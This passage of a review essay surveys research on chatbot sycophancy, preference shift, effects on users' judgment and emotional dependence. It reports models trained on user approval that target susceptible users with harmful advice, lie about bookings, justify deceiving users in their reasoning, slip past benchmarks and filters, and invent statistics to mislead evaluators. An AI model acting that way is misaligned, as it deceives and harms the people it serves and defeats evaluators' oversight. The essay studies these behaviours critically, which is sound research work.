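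A simplified example shows how targeting can raise approval. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and 2% only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it favours gets 100%. A provider that tracked only the average would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might well welcome the change.

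Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original, since benchmark questions seldom contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made some models look better on the benchmarks. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking environment, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

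They also had a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. If the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers, it would be evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Williams and colleagues are cautious about drawing that conclusion because other research has found that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

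This is an early result, and the use of simulated users limits what it can prove. The researchers decided what those users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a reply that encouraged their drug habit. It also can't show whether real people reveal their susceptibility as clearly as invented profiles do, or whether anyone would come to harm. Real users might also find out that no flight was booked and complain. The experiment does support the claim that if even a small group rewards harmful replies, and the model can recognise that group, then training on their approval can produce a model that harms them and treats everyone else well.

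The group may also be less fixed than in the experiment. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that vulnerability is a situation rather than a permanent trait. Someone who copes well in January may be much easier to influence in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. If so, a group that makes up 2% of users at any one time could include far more people over a year.

No one seems to have directly replicated this result yet, with simulated or real users. Two more recent projects used feedback from real people and found milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained model said "bye" more often, in up to 2.8% of messages compared with 0.72% before, even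 when the user had only typed gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports similar problems. Users gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and rarely rewarded a clarifying question even when it led to a good answer. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They still use these predictions as additional scores when ranking candidate answers, so user approval continues to influence the product, though less directly.

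Models can therefore game real approval signals, as Williams and colleagues assumed. But saying goodbye too early is much less harmful than encouraging theft, and developers may usually notice such faults before anything worse develops. A behaviour that affects few users and leaves the averages unchanged would be more worrying, because it is hard for developers to notice.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

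Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had real people judge models' work as evaluators, not as ordinary users. The models answered questions about long reading passages or wrote short programs, and the evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. With one of the two preference models used for reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

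The models invented supporting statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run, all without flattery. The evaluators earned more for judging correctly, so they had good reason to resist being misled. This looks like manipulation on the trickery account, or at least like the effects of manipulation, because the training produced arguments that led people into mistakes.

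The finding is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the reading passages so short that the language model could not have worked out the right answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The preference model was not given the passages, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to mislead.

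The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, appeared with a response from Wen's team. The team replied that cutting long texts is common in practice and that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long document. The critics, one of whom also worked on the Williams experiment, accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the Wen study measured how strong that incentive is under normal conditions.

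The dispute suggests that the incentive matters most when the model can't find the right answer and the preference model can't check it, because the model can then earn reward only by sounding right. In the corrected experiment, both were possible, so right answers earned more reward than answers that only sounded right. The case of the man who missed the birthday dinner is closer to the first situation, since nobody can look up whether he was selfish.

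### When the system changes what people want

In the cases so far, the system exploits users' wants without changing them. A system might also earn approval by changing what people want so that they become easier to please. This is called preference shift, in which a system changes the same wants by which its success is measured.

A woman who writes short stories might use an assistant for comments on her drafts. At first she values blunt criticism. If the assistant keeps providing it, she rates it 6 both this year and next. If it mixes in more and more praise, she likes that slightly less at first and rates it 5, but by next year she has come to love praise and finds criticism unpleasant, so she rates it 9. Her earlier self would have rated that second year a 3.

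| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving her tastes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Reshaping them, by her tastes at the time | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Reshaping them, by her starting tastes | 5 | 3 | 8 |

An optimiser that adds up the user's ratings as they come in chooses to reshape her tastes, because that scores 14 against 12 for the alternative. Judged by her original tastes, reshaping is worse, scoring 8 against 12. The optimiser can make this choice without a theory of her psychology if it has data in which users who received more praise gave higher ratings later.

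The result depends on how far ahead the optimiser plans. If it counts only the first year, it serves her, because 6 is more than 5. Reshaping loses 1 point now and gains 3 later, so it wins once the second year counts for more than a third as much as the first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences where the change from the first to the second is irreversible. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

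Making a system look less far ahead is at best a partial remedy. Clickbait wins a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that ignores the future would choose it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason.

A natural response is to score the assistant by the woman's original tastes. Carroll and colleagues studied this option by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind. They write θₜ for the person's beliefs, preferences and emotions at time t, and compare two ways of adding up the reward for each step:

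real-time reward = R(step 0; θ₀) + R(step 1; θ₁) + R(step 2; θ₂) + …

initial reward = R(step 0; θ₀) + R(step 1; θ₀) + R(step 2; θ₀) + …

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Under real-time reward, the system converts him whenever it plans for at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is a net gain. Under initial reward, it does not convert him, which seems right.

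But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward gives the system an incentive to keep him one. If he began to lose interest on his own, the system would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because by then the chatbot has had time to reinforce them.

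Neither the old preferences nor the new ones are a neutral standard, because the person may be glad to outgrow the old ones and the system helped to produce the new ones. We cannot decide which to trust from the numbers alone. For example, a piano pupil who likes easy tunes might score lessons with nothing else 6 and 6. Harder pieces would score 5 at first and 9 once the pupil had grown to love them, though by the pupil's original tastes the second score would be 3. These are the same figures as for the writer, yet most people would want the teacher to go ahead with the harder pieces. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose example can be retold so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics. Philosophers face a related problem with adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have fitted to their circumstances.

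Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Some still reward unwanted influence. One of their own proposals allows a system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. That would rule out converting Bob, but when the possible preferences disagree sharply, it can also rule out every other action. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

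The evidence that chat assistants shift preferences in this way is thin. The two-year example is invented, and the results about Bob are mathematical. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which would have given slower influence time to develop. The training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training over conversations of one or two steps. They take this as a limitation of their method, and the result may not hold for better methods of training over long conversations.

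The accounts of manipulation offer some help where the numbers do not. The piano teacher lets the pupil hear what is good in the harder pieces, so the pupil's taste changes for reasons the pupil can appreciate, whereas the writer's assistant has shown her nothing new about her stories. Consent also matters. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that platforms could ask people what they want to want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Either answer alone could be misleading. Before the change, the writer may not know what she would come to enjoy, and afterwards she answers with the tastes the assistant gave her. If she approved of the change both before and after it, the case for calling it manipulation would be much weaker.

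## Effects on a person's beliefs and judgment

A system can learn to please people without changing what they think, since people may enjoy flattery and discount it. To look for effects on real users, some researchers randomly assign people to talk to a flattering chatbot or not, while others examine records of everyday chatbot conversations. The experiments can establish causes, but they mostly measure what people say they will do. The records show real use, but not what the same users would have believed without the chatbot.

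### How often models take the user's side

Alongside their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the models are now more than a year old.

| What the models responded to | Human endorsement | Result for the models |
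|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | "48% higher" than humans |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | Not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues' headline finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They never say whether this is a relative increase, which would turn a human rate of 39% into 58%, or a gap of 49 percentage points. It is probably the latter, because they present the 51% for the Reddit posts as a difference from a human rate of 0%, and a relative increase over zero is impossible. They also present the 48% for the advice requests as a difference from 39%. On this reading, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the advice requests, more than twice the human rate.

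That percentage covers only replies that clearly endorsed the user's action or clearly declined to, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. For the rest, the model stayed neutral or answered the question without judging the action. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted in other ways.

The Reddit figure of 51% has a different weakness, because it could reflect poor moral judgment rather than flattery. The community had blamed every author in the set, and the researchers told the models to give only a verdict. A model choosing verdicts at random would have sided with the author half the time, which is almost exactly the average result.

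One example from the study, reported by the news site The Decoder, looks more like flattery. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human answer explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

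### What an endorsing reply changes

The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written a Reddit post that the community had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, the live chat described earlier, participants discussed their own conflicts. The table shows the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who received endorsement and those who received disapproval.

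| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when the conflict was real, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels and have already formed a view. The live chat is closest to ordinary use, so its figures are the best guide to effects there. But the researchers chose conditions in which opinions could easily change. They accepted only people who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four ambiguous examples, and turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits.

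Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy distorts judgment. The imagined conflicts support this if one accepts the community's verdict as the standard. The live chat shows only that people's views of their own conduct followed a position the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified or as unjustified, whatever the user described, and nobody assessed who had been at fault. Some of the people it endorsed may well have been right, and some of those it criticised may have become willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

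Most of these measures are stated intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will. The measure closest to actual behaviour was the messages participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflicts. After disapproving replies, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. But nobody sent these messages, and Cheng and colleagues did not check weeks later whether people in the live chat had made up with anyone.

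Endorsement also made people trust the adviser more. In the live chat, participants rated the endorsing model 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for integrity than others rated the disapproving one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Participants described the two models as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. People who mistake flattery for a neutral assessment have no reason to discount it. In one experiment, the effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

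A neutral, machine-like tone was as influential as a warm one, so removing friendly phrases would probably not be a sufficient safeguard. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

The researchers infer that almost anyone can be susceptible, because age, personality and similar traits made little difference to the results. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because an experiment with 800 people can detect an average effect fairly easily but could miss a real difference between, say, lonely and sociable people.

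### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Two of the researchers also worked on the Cheng study. The newer project added a comparison that the Cheng study lacked, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user.

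In another experiment, 1,099 people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot about a conflict with another person. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Much of the gap in the Cheng experiments may therefore have come from the disapproving replies, which may have made people doubt themselves, and the flattery may have had little effect.

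There are two reasons to be careful about this. First, the additional experiment's questions were about blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked how right people felt and whether they would make amends. Someone can become surer of their own conduct without thinking any worse of the other person. Second, if people again took neutral replies for mild approval, as in the Cheng study, the experiment compared strong approval with weak approval and would understate the effect of flattery. Researchers could settle the matter by asking the original questions in an experiment with endorsing, neutral and disapproving replies.

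The longest of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. People in the sycophantic group felt no more certain of their views than people in the neutral group, and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. The two groups also had practically the same intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong. Certainty in the sycophantic group did not grow over the three weeks, so this study provides no evidence that small effects on judgment accumulate.

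Two differences did appear. People in the sycophantic group expressed stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers attribute about 41% of this difference to a comparison, since the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. (The study also found changes in whom people wanted to ask for advice, which belong with reliance.)

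The two groups' average satisfaction differed by 0.20 standard deviations (a Cohen's d of 0.20). The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Distortion in real conversations

Participants in experiments talk about what the researchers ask them to. Sharma and colleagues instead took a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these for three kinds of disempowerment potential, each as none, mild, moderate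 or severe:

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. If a user hears clicking from the television and thinks a neighbour is spying on them, a model that readily agrees would score moderate. Confirming an elaborate delusion would score severe.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI. Regularly asking whether one is a good person would be moderate, and trusting nobody else's ethical guidance would be severe.
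- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Repeatedly asking what to do would be moderate, and doing so across many areas of life would be severe.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. The researchers also looked for "actualised" distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that a distortion had occurred. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100), actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about one in 5,600), and no actualised distortion of value judgments.

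The rates differed widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

The 8% measures the potential for harm, not how often harm occurred. Two of the three ratings depend mainly on how much the user delegates, so someone who keeps asking how to answer an ex-partner's messages could count even if the replies are sensible. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls which treatments a patient can get and much of what the patient understands about them, but harms the patient only by misusing that control.

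The cases in which harm actually occurred are more troubling. Some users came to believe that they were under surveillance, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of them expressed no regret. Others regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

It is harder to tell how much the AI contributed. In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. Typically the user brought a belief and asked for confirmation, the model gave it, and the user built on it. A user who then writes "you've opened my eyes" has clearly accepted the belief, but may have half held it before the conversation. The beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which is hard to check, as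 in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

### How reliable are the ratings?

To test the ratings, Sharma and colleagues had one person label 50 conversations on seven scales, one for each of the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as this person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure overstates the agreement, because on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

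Because these events are rare, small classification errors could also distort the estimates. The 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus had wrongly given this rating to just 0.5% of the 110,000 conversations it read, around 550 of the 1,140 cases, nearly half, would be false. A test on 50 conversations could not reveal such a small error rate. For actualised distortion, the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check against.

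Other errors would make the rates too low. The first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have classed as moderate or severe for one of the three kinds of potential. The actualised rates also leave out users who act on bad advice and never mention it again, and those who never notice that anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that their actualised rates are probably lower bounds, though they warn against treating any of the figures as precise. The sample covers only one company's product, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. People who choose other assistants may differ from Claude's users, and those assistants certainly differ from Claude.

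### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. As mentioned earlier, users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They did so for all three kinds and across topics.

Conversations with actualised reality distortion still received more approval than the baseline, but those with actualised distortion of actions or value judgments received much less. The method partly explains this difference, because the researchers identified distorted actions and value judgments largely through expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the researchers found no confirmed example of actualised value judgment distortion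 on which to test the classifier.

The result for beliefs is more informative, and fits the earlier point that users rarely complain about mistakes they haven't noticed. A provider that relied on thumbs-down clicks to find harmful conversations might find one that led to a text message the user regretted, but would tend to miss one involving a delusion.

Users chose whether to give ratings, so those who did may differ from those who didn't. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. Ibrahim and colleagues partly addressed this by having 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third or so expected if style made no difference. They tended to say that it understood them best or was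 easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

User approval affects training only if the preference model picks it up. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts, selected because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best from samples of increasing size. A preference model that favoured disempowering replies should have picked them more often as the samples grew, but their share barely changed.

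This is better news than the thumbs data would suggest, but only moderately reassuring. The preference model did not filter out disempowering replies, even though its training was supposed to make it favour honest and harmless ones. A flat average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy in public preference models. And the AI grader used to identify disempowering replies sometimes classified near-identical replies differently.

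### The increase during 2025

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but it stayed below 10%. Actualised distortion also increased that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, and the new models may have contributed to it. But the increase built up over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have been more sudden. People also began to use Claude more for personal topics, where the rates are higher, but this cannot fully explain the increase because the rates also rose within those topics.

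The mix of people giving feedback may have changed too. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model prevents 300 of those failures and users don't rate the conversations that now succeed, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% to about 7% of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and their data do not show that any particular model caused the increase.

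### Are the effects too small to matter?

These studies give good reasons to doubt that chatbot approval seriously harms people's judgment. The largest effects come from imagined conflicts and from comparisons with a disapproving chatbot. With a neutral comparison and three weeks of use, the clearest change in people's lives was a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction, and humility and certainty did not measurably change. Severe cases in real conversations are rare, and many of those users were already looking for confirmation. A real loss of judgment would also mean reasoning worse without the chatbot, and none of these studies tested for that.

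The human comparison may also be too strict. The human answers in the Cheng study came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and strangers on the internet can be blunt without facing consequences. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel may ask a close friend, who will often take their side. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, people valued validation from those close to them more than validation from an AI. Replacing a loyal friend with a sycophantic chatbot might not change much.

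A common response to such low rates is that they still add up to many conversations because AI is so widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The same arithmetic, applied to their rate of actualised distortion, gives 48,000 conversations a day in which someone appears to have adopted a distorted belief. Fewer people would be involved, since one person in a crisis may have many such conversations.

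Small average effects can also matter for people who are already vulnerable. Suppose that satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve, and that the least satisfied 5% of people are at risk of becoming isolated. If everyone's satisfaction dropped by 0.20 standard deviations, about 7.4% would fall below the same threshold, an increase of nearly half. Hardly anybody would notice the change in themselves. The calculation assumes that the drop is the same for everyone, which no study has shown.

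Chatbots have so many users that concern about the people affected is justified even if the true rates are half of what Sharma and colleagues estimate. Scale is much weaker evidence on whether chatbots make people's judgment better or worse overall, because it multiplies the benefits too. If chatbots talked users out of a false belief in one in a thousand of the same 100 million daily conversations, that would be 100,000 corrections a day, more than the number of severe cases. Sharma and colleagues studied risks and did not count such corrections, so their data can't show which number is larger.

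## Attachment, reliance and handing over decisions

Small effects on judgment would matter more if they reinforced themselves. For example, a new manager might ask a chatbot how to tell a colleague that his reports keep arriving late. It tells her she has every right to be annoyed and drafts a message. Sending it is easier than talking to him, so she asks again when the next problem comes up. A year later, she has had few awkward conversations herself, finds them harder than she used to, and needs the chatbot more.

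This loop works only if the pleasant answers bring her back, the return visits replace practice, and the lost practice increases her need for the next answer. Even then, her use might level off. If ten extra consultations this month lead to five more next month, those lead to two or three the month after, and the total stops at about twenty. Her use keeps growing only if ten consultations lead to at least ten more.

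### Three kinds of dependence

People call several different things dependence, and someone can have one without the others.

Emotional attachment means being fond of the system and feeling sad or distressed at losing it. People are attached to friends and dogs without being any less autonomous. Attachment reduces autonomy when it keeps someone doing something they would rather stop, such as talking to a companion app until two in the morning despite resolving every evening not to.

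Reliance on advice means asking the system what to do and acting on the answer. A patient who takes the antibiotics a doctor prescribes is sensibly relying on advice. Reliance becomes a problem when people stop weighing their own values in decisions that depend on them, or when they could not notice bad advice. Xu and colleagues describe this as decisions migrating to the system. They treat it separately from relational risk, where the chatbot becomes the main outlet for someone's feelings. The manager, for example, may rely heavily on her chatbot without feeling any attachment to it.

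Loss of skill means doing worse without the system than one did before having it. For the owner of the GPS receiver mentioned earlier, losing the ability to navigate by the stars is harmless because the receiver picks only the route. She still picks the destination and can tell whether she has arrived. Losing the ability to decide where to go would be harmful, and so would losing a skill needed to check the tool. If the manager can no longer tell a fair complaint from an unfair one, she can't tell whether the chatbot's advice is good.

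The trials described below measured attachment, reliance and social life. None tested how people handle a difficult decision or a quarrel without the chatbot, so they cannot show whether anyone lost a skill.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, which differed in the mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

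The most worrying result is that people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' answers on the first day. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might use the chatbot more because they are lonely, and the adjustment would not account for this.

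The differences between the assigned groups were small, and some were unexpected. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who could choose their own topics. For the same amount of time spent, people using either voice were less dependent than people using text. That comparison is also imperfect, because the voices led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 for text).

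On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The trial gives little reason to think that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day makes most people dependent, and its evidence on heavier use is only correlational.

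### Wanting without benefiting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this "steering vector" made the model joke, express feelings and take a personal interest in the user, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They made five versions of the model and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one of them every weekday for four weeks.

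The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
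| How helpful the model was | No clear difference (+0.2) |
| Emotional health | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health, including loneliness | No clear difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

Participants in this trial wanted the system without benefiting from it, if benefit means better health. The warmer models improved people's mood a little after each conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks and left no lasting gain. Calling this harm would go too far, since people also enjoy television series that do nothing for their health. The evidence of craving is also limited. Sadness at parting rose over the month with every version, and more with the warmer ones, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access and some sadness is ordinary.

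Kirk and colleagues also classed 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the system more while liking it less. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and each group would contain 25% if both trends were coin flips. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed the pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one in every 11, or about nine points.

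The best sign of a loop came from comparing conversation topics. Kirk and colleagues had assigned some people to talk about their emotional lives and others about politics. Reliance was 7.2 points higher in the emotional group after one week and 10.1 points higher after four. But the measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the model, acting on its advice and using its information, so it could rise without anyone's judgment getting worse. Emotional health ended slightly lower in the emotional group, by 0.06 standard deviations.

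A provider that optimises for approval using ratings from short first conversations would overestimate how much people will like a warm model a month later. Warmth at half the maximum strength was the most appealing setting and also produced the most attachment. The researchers scored the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on the same scale, and by their scoring models had been getting warmer since 2023.

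### Asking a chatbot or a friend

The manager in the example stops practising because the chatbot replaces conversations with people. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants each week how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned chatbot and to people close to them. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot still preferred people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than those with a neutral one. Feeling understood statistically explained much of this difference. The difference appeared early and persisted, but it did not grow, as it should have if the feedback loop were strong.

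In a separate experiment by the same team, participants who had discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot thought it would take slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand it. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. If people then skip the conversation with the friend, they could lose practice at having such conversations. But the three-week trial found no difference in how much time people spent with others.

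In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked the main services. Compared with the one-day group, people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their working hours, mood and wider well-being did not measurably change.

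Only 3.2% of these users' earlier conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Most people used ChatGPT for work and information, and some of those who gave it up described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could therefore also reduce contact with people, just by being useful. The result supports one link of the loop but weakens the claim that pleasing people drives it.

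The effect is small, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey compared with 74% of the other, though adjusting for this difference gave similar results. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the most attached users. Two weeks after the trial, the abstainers were still less lonely and also reported feeling more competent and autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. The differences in competence and autonomy had not been significant when the abstinence ended, so they are hard to interpret, and feeling autonomous is different from deciding well.

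The abstainers' later use of AI counts against a strong loop for typical users. They reported using it less than the other group did, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference.

### When dependence helps

An isolated person may have nobody to ask except a chatbot, although someone with friends may lose something by asking a chatbot instead. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people in a week-long study felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so part of the decline had another cause, but on most days the chatbot users were less lonely after their session than the controls. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' emotional and general well-being compared with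 students who did not get it.

The same review describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. The finding suggests that people are better company than chatbots, but a lonely person usually has no one to text in the middle of the night.

Xu and colleagues cite documented cases of companion chatbots easing suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. They argue that making every system colder would remove this support and lead users to look for it in less supervised products.

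There is also a case for handing over decisions under stress. A tenant who is too frightened to read an eviction notice has little practical autonomy, and a chatbot that explains the deadline and the options may restore some of it. Someone who knows they send cruel messages when angry might also decide, while calm, to run anything they write in anger past a chatbot before sending it, so that relying on the chatbot serves their own considered aim.

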